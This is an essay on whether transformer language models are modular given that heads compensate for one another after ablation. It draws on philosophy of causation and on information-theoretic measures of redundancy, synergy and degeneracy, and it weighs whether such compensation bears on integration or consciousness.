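In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if it consists of groups whose members affect one another strongly but affect outsiders only weakly. His example is a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but across the building in days. A single pass through a transformer has no such slow evening out, so the closest equivalent is a difference in how strongly heads affect one another. If a transformer is nearly decomposable in this sense, ablating a head should change a few closely linked heads a lot and the others very little.

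Another claim is that each architectural part has one function. Researchers tend to assume this when they label a head a "name mover". If the claim is right, ablating the head should harm the same ability on every kind of text and not affect other abilities.

Dissociability concerns pairs of abilities. In a double dissociation, damage to one part harms one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls double dissociation neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity.

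Independent changeability comes from the philosophy of causation. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, counts parts as modular if the behaviour of one can in principle be changed without changing that of the others. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, quotes Woodward's fuller 2008 definition, which describes a system by equations, one for each quantity that depends on others. The system is modular if each equation still holds when someone changes its inputs within some range, and if any dependent quantity can be set from outside so that only its own equation stops holding.

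Boone illustrates this with a mousetrap. The hammer's starting position depends on the catch and the holding bar, and the force of the blow depends on the starting position and the spring. If you pull the hammer back by hand, the catch and bar no longer determine where it starts, but the starting position and the spring still determine the force in the same way.

| Meaning of "modular" | What an ablation should show | What would count against it |
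|---|---|---|
| Near-decomposability | Large changes in a few linked parts and small changes elsewhere | Changes of similar size throughout the network |
| One function per part | Harm to the same ability in every context | Harm to unrelated abilities, or different harm in different contexts |
| Dissociability | Removing A harms only task 1, and removing B harms only task 2 | No removal that harms one task and spares the other |
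| Independent changeability | Other parts may give new outputs, but they follow the same rules | Other parts follow new rules |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Boone notes that a system made of separate subsystems should allow independent changes, but a system without them can too.

In the everyday sense, a module is a part you can remove without changing how the other parts work. "How the other parts work" could mean what they output or the rule by which they turn inputs into outputs. Most of the disagreement about self-repair comes from this ambiguity.

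### The argument from self-repair

A network that keeps working after losing a part doesn't need to have its functions spread across the whole network, as a crude version of the argument assumes. If two units feed an OR gate and exchange no signals, the system still survives the loss of either one. Parts can also depend on one another completely without making the system robust. In a long chain where each part needs the output of the one before, the whole system fails if any part does.

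A stronger argument relies on the fact that the surviving parts respond:

1. A part is a module only if we can state what it contributes without mentioning what the other parts are doing.
2. When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 small, several later heads contribute differently, and the model's score depends on this change.
3. The ablation only reveals this dependence. The same later heads respond to the name movers in the intact model too.
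4. So we can't state what those later heads contribute without mentioning the name movers.
5. So those later heads are not modules.

The model did worse when Gong and colleagues prevented the backups from responding, which is good evidence that the heads' response matters. But the argument doesn't cover two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7. Nothing the name movers write can reach these two, so in relation to the name movers they are like the sealed units.

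The evidence that the dependence exists in the intact model is also uneven, since only four of the eight backup heads showed a measurable response in the graded tests. The argument therefore applies, at most, to some of the heads involved in the best-known case of self-repair.

The more serious problem is the requirement that we can state what a module contributes without mentioning the other parts. If a part's contribution is its output, almost no machine has modules. A calculator's display shows different digits depending on what the arithmetic unit sends it, yet we still count the display as a separate part. If the contribution is the part's rule for producing outputs, the requirement is reasonable, but compensation doesn't show that transformers fail to meet it, because heads can change their outputs without changing their rules.

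A critic can reply that the display and the backup heads depend on other parts in different ways. The display needs the arithmetic unit's result to do its job, whereas a backup head copies less when another head has already done the same job. To explain why the backup head behaves this way, we would probably have to describe the whole group of copying heads.

That is a fair point about explanation, but the rule refers to a signal in the residual stream, not to any particular head. A researcher can stand in for a name mover by supplying that signal, as McDougall and colleagues did for the negative heads.

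### Mitchell's argument and Woodward's reply

In the passages that Boone quotes, Mitchell's argument concerns gene knockouts that have no effect on the organism even after researchers have removed every copy of the gene. The remaining genes may have reorganised. A gene then "functions in a different way when another part of the network is removed", so the genes are not independently changeable. Mitchell doesn't count a knockout as a failure of modularity if a spare copy simply takes over, because the other causal relationships can stay as they were and researchers can find the copy and disable it too.

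Boone uses a petrol engine to illustrate the difference between redundancy and reorganisation. An engine with redundancy has a second carburettor that takes over if the first fails. An engine that could reorganise would respond to broken spark plugs by turning itself into a diesel engine.

Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, explains why a changed output is not enough to show reorganisation. Suppose gene 1 affects the activity of gene 2, which affects the activity of gene 3. A mutation in gene 1 may change the activity of both other genes, but if gene 3 still responds to each level of gene 2's activity as it did before, the description is modular. Woodward also describes a chain-reaction machine in which pulling a string releases a toy bus, which rolls down a ramp and knocks a ball off a platform. If the string is cut, the ball still falls when someone pushes the bus down the ramp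 by hand, so the cut hasn't changed the bus's effect on the ball.

Real compensation can work this way. Boone describes an experiment by Swensen and Bean on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire in bursts. The bursts depend on a small net flow of current into the cell after each spike, and sodium supplies most of the inward flow. When the researchers partly blocked the sodium channels with a drug, the cells kept firing in bursts. The block changed the shape of each spike, which roughly halved the outward flow of potassium. This smaller potassium flow still affected the net current in the same way.

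Woodward does accept that modularity can fail. His example is a hypothetical gene network in which knocking out one gene removes some links between the other genes and creates new ones. The remaining genes now follow different rules, so a description of the original network no longer applies to them.

Boone defends modularity more broadly. Swensen and Bean also studied mice born without the gene for one kind of sodium channel. The mice's cells had more calcium channels, and their potassium current responded less to calcium, so at least one rule seems to have changed. Boone still considers the system modular, because the knockout caused the changes.

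If modularity allowed every change that an intervention causes, hardly anything could violate it. In Woodward's hypothetical network, for example, the knockout causes the new links, so this standard would count that network as modular. Whether the other parts still follow the same rules is a stricter and more informative test.

### Fixed weights and changing outputs

Transformers pass this stricter test exactly. Let $c_i$ be the output of component $i$, $r_i$ the residual stream it reads, and $f_i$ the function that its weights define. The network then has one equation for each component:

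$$c_i = f_i(r_i).$$

Ablating component $k$ replaces the equation $c_k = f_k(r_k)$ with $c_k = c'$, where $c'$ is the replacement output. The weights stay the same, so every other equation still holds. Later components give new outputs only because their inputs $r_i$ now contain a different term.

The toy counterweight from the graded test behaved this way: its contribution rose from nothing to 1 logit while its rule stayed the same.

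Interactions don't violate independent changeability either. Woodward gives the example of a match that lights only if someone strikes it and oxygen is present. The two causes interact, but a burning match would still start a fire if it had been lit some other way. So the extra damage from removing name movers and backups together is not, by itself, a failure of this kind of modularity.

Whether a transformer looks modular also depends on how we describe it, since Woodward treats modularity as a feature of descriptions. Suppose we draw a diagram of the intact model, with a link wherever a head moves information from one token to another. Ablating the name movers makes some backups attend more to "Mary", so the diagram no longer fits. If we instead describe the matrices that determine where each head attends, the same description holds before and after ablation.

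A critic could fairly object that this defence is too easy, because a transformer with random weights would also pass the test, although it has learned nothing and none of its heads has a recognisable role. Any program that runs a fixed sequence of functions would pass too. Independent changeability in this sense doesn't distinguish a well-organised network from a tangled one, and no result about self-repair could have shown that transformers lack it.

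The defence also applies only while the weights are fixed. If developers remove a head and train the model further, the remaining weights change, and the old rules may stop holding. Boone similarly argues that a system may be modular just after an intervention but look different once slower feedback has acted. Mitchell's argument could therefore apply to a model that recovers through retraining, even though it fails for one that recovers within a single pass.

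### Cartwright's objection

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that the causal Markov condition, a standard principle of causal inference, is implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Boone notes that they have at times described modularity as part of the concept of causation. If that were right, parts that failed the test for modularity wouldn't be causes.

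Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many ordinary causal systems aren't modular. She focuses on a version of modularity that requires every effect to have its own cause, which affects nothing else in the system. In a toaster, the lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. Bolts hold the rack to the lever, so no separate cause can move the rack independently, but the lever still causes it to move.

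Cartwright argues that the bolts are part of what makes this toaster obey its particular laws, rather than a cause at work while it runs. This is her answer to the objection that the bolts are the rack's own cause. She also imagines a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can alter one step without disturbing all the others. If causation required modularity, the steps inside couldn't cause one another, even if they closely resembled ordinary causes.

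In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) restated their argument in reply to Cartwright's criticisms, some of which they did not accept. The dispute matters for transformers mainly because it limits what a failure of modularity would mean. Even if backup heads could not be changed independently, they could still cause the model to answer "Mary".

Whether a transformer meets Cartwright's version of the requirement depends heavily on the researcher's access to it. In ordinary use, the only way to influence a head is to change the text, which changes many other heads too, so the heads are like the lever and the rack. A researcher who can edit activations supplies the separate cause that each head otherwise lacks. For a customer who can only send prompts, the model is closer to the sealed device.

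### Heads, groups and subspaces

The argument so far assumes that attention heads are the right units to test. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Layers don't seem to be the right units either, since some representations may span several of them. If heads are the wrong units, interdependence among them doesn't show that the network has no separable parts.

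One response is to group the heads that compensate for one another. Strand and Oftedal, in *Causation and counterfactual dependence in robust biological systems*, similarly suggest describing a genetic system at a lower resolution when a backup hides the effect of a knockout. In GPT-2 small, that would mean treating the name movers and backups as one name-copying unit, so that compensation happens inside the unit.

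Merging heads into one part is easiest to justify when they are exact copies. Suppose an engineer replaces one head with two identical heads that each write half as much. The network computes exactly what it did before, so a sensible test of modularity should give the same result, and it will if the two heads count as one part. But the eight backup heads are not copies of the name movers. They attend to different names in the intact model, so a case for merging them has to be based on how they behave.

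Grouping also has no obvious stopping point. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and eight backups together, the model kept about half its score. A defender of modularity could add the heads responsible for the remaining half, then the suppressors, then whatever compensates for those. Eventually the group would contain the whole network, which would count as separable only because nothing is outside it.

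Groups of heads that suit one task may not suit another, either. Head 10.7 suppresses repeated words on all kinds of text, and most of the name movers and backups also help continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so a grouping based on the name task would not match these other uses.

Another response is to look for separable directions instead of separable heads or neurons. A set of directions is called a subspace, and one neuron can take part in several subspaces. Saha and colleagues tested this idea in recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their state from one step to the next. They compared two unrelated tasks. One required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required it to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

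They scored how cleanly two ablations separated the tasks, taking collateral damage into account. In networks whose units use the smooth function tanh, removing groups of units scored 0.00, and searching for better groups raised this only to 0.08. Removing subspaces instead scored 0.37 if the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 if they did not. These networks therefore had separable functions that didn't line up with their units.

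The evidence for language models is weaker, because Saha and colleagues didn't ablate them. They found one subspace in which sentences with the same grammar are close together and another in which paraphrases are close together. This shows that the model's activations contain information about grammar and meaning in separable form. It doesn't show that removing the grammar subspace would damage the model's grammar and leave its handling of meaning intact, or that later layers wouldn't compensate.

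### When regrouping becomes unfalsifiable

If researchers may choose new parts whenever the old ones fail, no result can count against modularity. In Erramilli's toy program, including the finished letter detector in the list of parts was enough to make an interaction disappear.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It would judge a set of parts by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change the network, and different sets may suit different purposes. This makes regrouping legitimate, provided the new parts predict something that researchers didn't use to choose them.

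Saha and colleagues meet this standard in part. They tested their subspaces on new data and limited how far the transformation could stretch some directions relative to others. Their method can also give negative results, as it did for groups of tanh units. Dropping the requirement that directions be at right angles didn't always raise the score. In networks with a different kind of unit, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.70.

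Circuits can fail such a test too. Wang and colleagues searched for removals that would affect their 26-head circuit and the full model differently, and they found some, so the circuit left out heads that matter after some kinds of damage. Gong and colleagues had more success on a narrower test, where adding heads to a smaller circuit made it better at predicting the effect of removing the name movers.

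### How each claim fares

The claim that each part has one function is weak as a general rule, though mostly for reasons other than self-repair. The findings that Sharkey and colleagues review suggest that many neurons and heads have no single function. Defenders of the claim can point to head 10.7, where copy suppression explains most of its effect across ordinary text. They can also say that "backup" describes a head's role on one task, while its function is copying, but head 11.2 mainly copies the wrong name in the intact model.

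Near-decomposability depends on how strong the connections are, and the evidence for it is mixed. The later layers of Llama 3.1 70B affect one another only slightly, and in GPT-2 small the separate effects of groups of heads predict most of what ablations do. But Llama's early layers affect later ones considerably, neighbouring layers in most model families partly cancel each other's effects, and the name movers interact strongly with their suppressors.

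Wimsatt criticised Simon's paper about a decade later in *Complexity and Organization*. In Boone's summary, he argued that parts of complex systems typically interact so much that their functions overlap, which makes it hard to divide the system into modules. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that this difficulty may increase with model size, since the response to an ablation involved many more heads in the largest Pythia model than in a small one. A map of how strongly every pair of heads interacts would be a more direct test. Near-decomposability predicts that the strong interactions would fall into small clusters.

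Self-repair affects dissociability most directly, because it can hide the damage that a dissociation requires. If ablating one head harms neither of two tasks, the tasks may still depend on different groups of heads. To find out, researchers would have to remove each group along with its backups and measure both tasks each time. Most self-repair experiments measure only one task, so they leave this question open. The recurrent networks show that a double dissociation can exist even when no group of units reveals it.

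Independent changeability holds exactly for the functions that the weights define, but it can fail for the shorter descriptions that researchers usually want. For example, "this head contributes almost nothing to the name task" is true of some backup heads only while the name movers are working. A description that includes how the head responds to the name movers is true whether or not they are working. Researchers have a fairly compact description of this kind for head 10.7, but not for the neurons that compensate for head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, where different neurons compensate on different prompts.

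## What compensation implies for integration and claims about minds

Some theories tie consciousness to integration, meaning that a system as a whole does something its parts do not do separately. In 1998, Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that every conscious experience is a single whole and also one of a vast number of possible experiences, and that the brain activity behind it should combine both features. Tononi later developed this idea into integrated information theory (IIT). *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes IIT as concerned with the information that a system's current state carries about its own past and future states, over and above what its parts carry.

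A network can survive the loss of one part because other parts can do the same job. This is close to the opposite of integration, where the network depends on all the parts together, and information theory has separate measures for the two. Self-repair can still look like integration because the rest of the network responds when one part fails.

### Redundancy and synergy in two bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits that $X$ tells us about $Y$. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources tell us about a target into four amounts:

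$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source alone, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The first source alone therefore gives $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and the second gives $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$.

Suppose $Y$ is a coin toss and both sources are copies of the result. Either source gives the full bit of information about $Y$ and the other adds nothing, so the bit is redundant. Now suppose the sources are two separate coin tosses, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (the XOR function). Either toss alone gives no information about $Y$, but together they determine it, so the bit is synergistic.

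When several components carry the same information, losing one does no harm, but without one of the inputs to XOR we can only guess the output. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accordingly associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility. They also point out that "integration" can mean either that parts all carry the same information (redundancy) or that they jointly produce information none of them has alone (synergy). Only the second meaning fits a theory about a whole that does more than its parts.

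A name mover and a backup head resemble the two copies, because either can supply the name. The backup also responds to the name mover, though, and this makes the comparison less simple. Suppose the bit is which of two names is correct, and the backup writes nothing while the name mover works but writes the correct name when it fails:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
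|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Name mover and silent backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same pair, name mover disabled in half the runs | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

In the intact model, the silent backup head always gives the same output, so it carries no information about the name. Measurements on the intact model would therefore miss the redundancy.

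If a researcher disables the name mover at random in half the runs, each head reveals the name half the time, and together they always reveal it. The equations don't determine the four amounts in this case, so the table uses a common rule that sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information the two heads provide separately. Half a bit then counts as synergistic, because the backup's response ensures that at least one head always reveals the name. A rule that gave a lower value for redundancy would lower synergy by the same amount.

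A spare telephone line that connects only when the main line fails would get the same score, but few people would call the two lines a unified whole. Dependence between parts can therefore produce some synergy even when either part can do the job alone. Dependence can also exist without spare capacity, as with the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, most of which replaced none of the missing signal.

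### The 1999 measures of degeneracy and redundancy

The backup heads look more like degeneracy than exact redundancy. Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of both in "Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks" (1999). They consider a system $X$ with $n$ elements and an output $O$. Because elements can be correlated with the output without influencing it, they inject random noise into some of the elements and measure how much information those elements then share with the output. They write this quantity as $MI^P$, with P for perturbation.

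Redundancy is the sum of what the elements share with the output one at a time, minus what the whole system shares with it:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j;O) - MI^P(X;O).$$

Degeneracy takes in groups of every size. For each size $k$, it takes the average information from groups of $k$ elements and subtracts a proportional share of the whole system's information:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\langle MI^P(X^k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\Big].$$

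*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* uses this version. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give an equivalent one, which splits the system into two groups in every possible way and compares the information from the groups with that from the whole.

Three imaginary systems show how the measures differ. Each has four elements, and any one of them alone shares one unit of information with the output:

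| Effect of the elements on the output | One element | Two | Three | Four | Degeneracy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls a different part of it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All affect it in the same way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Effects differ, but any two elements can produce every output | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Identical elements have the most redundancy. Elements with different but overlapping effects have the most degeneracy, because small groups of them can do everything the whole system can, but no single element can.

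Tononi, Sporns and Edelman compared degeneracy with what they call complexity. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* explains that complexity is high when small groups of elements are nearly independent of one another but the system as a whole is far from independent, so it requires both integration and specialisation. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, reports that whenever degeneracy increased in Tononi and colleagues' neural network models, complexity also rose considerably. Complexity was low both when the neurons fired independently and when they fired nearly in step, even though redundancy was high in the second case.

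Redundancy can even lower a network's measured integration. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011) measures the information that a network processes beyond what its individual units process, and notes that the negative of this quantity has been used to measure redundancy. For two sources, this kind of subtraction gives synergy minus redundancy, so the two copies score −1, XOR scores +1, and adding spare copies lowers the score. But a low score doesn't rule out synergy, because a network with a lot of both synergy and redundancy could score zero.

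The best argument from self-repair to integration relies on the 1999 result that degeneracy correlates with complexity in simulations of small neural networks. If backup heads are degenerate and the correlation also holds in transformers, then finding backups might be indirect evidence that a transformer is integrated. But we can't infer how complex a transformer is from a correlation in small simulated networks.

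### What researchers would have to measure in a transformer

A researcher could apply the 1999 measures to GPT-2 small by treating the heads as the elements and the difference between the two names' logits as the output. They would inject noise into a group of heads, run the model many times, and estimate how much information the group shares with the output, then repeat this for groups of every size. Measuring complexity would also require knowing how strongly the heads' outputs depend on one another.

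With 144 heads, there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible groups. The three name movers and eight backups form only 2,047, so studying those heads is realistic. But each head writes a long vector, and estimating information from long vectors takes a lot of data. The researcher would probably have to reduce each vector to one number, such as the head's direct contribution to the score, and would lose whatever else the head wrote.

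*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* describes two further difficulties. In simulated networks whose units could stay constant, cutting connections increased the measured degeneracy, because the measure didn't distinguish robust units from isolated ones. A silent backup could cause the same problem. In networks of 100 units, the estimates stopped rising once the noise affected more than about 20 units, because the simulations were too short to sample enough of the possible states.

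Existing ablation results can't replace these measurements. Calculating an information measure requires data on how the output varies over many disturbances, and an ablation usually gives only one change in the score.

### Synergy and redundancy among attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy and redundancy in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of the models, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token of a 100-token response. They then estimated, for every pair of heads, how much information about the pair's later activity was redundant and how much was synergistic.

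Interactions between heads were mostly synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also damaged the heads by adding noise to them. Damaging the most synergistic quarter reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than damaging random heads did, and damaging the redundant heads had the smallest effect. They take this as evidence that synergy is fragile. Depth may explain some of the difference, since the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, where damage can affect many later computations.

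Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mostly among heads in later layers, where redundancy predominates. This fits the comparison between backups and copies, but neither study tested whether the repaired heads are the redundant ones. Both groups studied Pythia-1B, so a researcher could compare each head's self-repair with where it falls between redundant and synergistic.

Even a clear match would leave several questions open. The length of a head's output shows how strongly the head writes but not what it writes, so a head could copy "Mary" in one run and "John" in another with the same output length. The study also measures how well heads' activity predicts their own later activity, not how well it predicts the model's answer. It leaves out the MLPs, which supplied almost all the compensation at Chinchilla's layer 23. As Riedl and Rosas point out, it also covers only pairs of heads.

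Larger groups are hard to analyze because the number of terms in the decomposition grows extremely fast. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation impractical for six or more sources, and *Shannon invariants* (2025) proposes an alternative that scales better. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) measured groups of three heads in the first layers of GPT-2, BERT and another model, and reports that every group was redundant. Heads in the same layer can't respond to one another, so this redundancy doesn't involve self-repair.

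### From compensation to consciousness

An argument from self-repair to consciousness would need several steps, and the ablation evidence supports only the early ones:

| Step | Support from ablation |
|---|---|
| When one component is lost, others respond and offset some of the damage | Strong, in many models |
| The components already affect one another in the intact model | Good for many of the components tested, but not for every backup |
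| Together, the components do something that none of them does separately | None from self-repair alone, since spare capacity and released suppression can both produce it |
| The whole system has the kind of integration that the theory requires | None |
| A system with that kind of integration is conscious | None, since this is a claim of the theory |

The synergy that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured is some evidence for the third step, and ordinary circuits provide more. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, which do a different job. The evidence for this cooperation is that the model fails without the S-inhibition heads, not that it recovers.

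Inferring integration in IIT's sense from compensation is much harder. IIT's measure of integrated information, $\Phi$, depends on calculating what information would be lost under every possible division of a system into parts. The theory also applies to physical systems, so the relevant parts would be those of the computer running the model, not the model's attention heads. Barrett and colleagues argue that $\Phi$ is not well defined for real physical systems, and say that nobody has computed it for one. IIT also requires feedback within the system, which a single forward pass lacks. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reproduces an example in which a mostly feedforward network has a $\Phi$ of 0.48, compared with 11,452 for a highly recurrent one.

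Not all theories in this tradition claim that integration is enough for consciousness. Tononi and Edelman's original hypothesis did not include a sufficient condition for consciousness. Barrett and colleagues describe a "weak" form of IIT, in which researchers look for measurable features that accompany consciousness in particular situations and make no universal claim.

Neuroscientists learn something about consciousness by disturbing a brain and watching the rest of it respond. In the experiments that Barrett and colleagues review, researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the head and recorded the brain's electrical activity. In people who were awake, the response spread widely and varied from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stayed local and uniform. The researchers summarise how widespread and varied the response is in an index that doctors now use to assess patients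 with brain injuries.

The brain index measures how widespread and varied the brain's response is, whether or not that response repairs anything. Ablating a head looks like a similar experiment, but self-repair measures how much of one token's lost logit the network recovers, and a single later component could produce all of that recovery. Researchers could also check the brain index by comparing people who were awake with people who were asleep or anaesthetised, but they have no comparable reference cases for language models.

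No author appears to have defended the whole argument from self-repair to consciousness. Rushing and Nanda, for example, draw no conclusion about minds. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to score higher on a measure inspired by IIT, but states that a high score doesn't imply consciousness. Its measure also leaves out irreducibility, which an argument from integration would need.

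Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues come closest, comparing the synergistic heads with synergistic regions of the human brain, which are especially vulnerable when injury or drugs cause a loss of consciousness. They do not conclude that language models are conscious. Their evidence for synergy is that damaging these heads does unusual harm, whereas an argument from self-repair would have to start from the opposite observation, that a model can lose certain heads and still do well.
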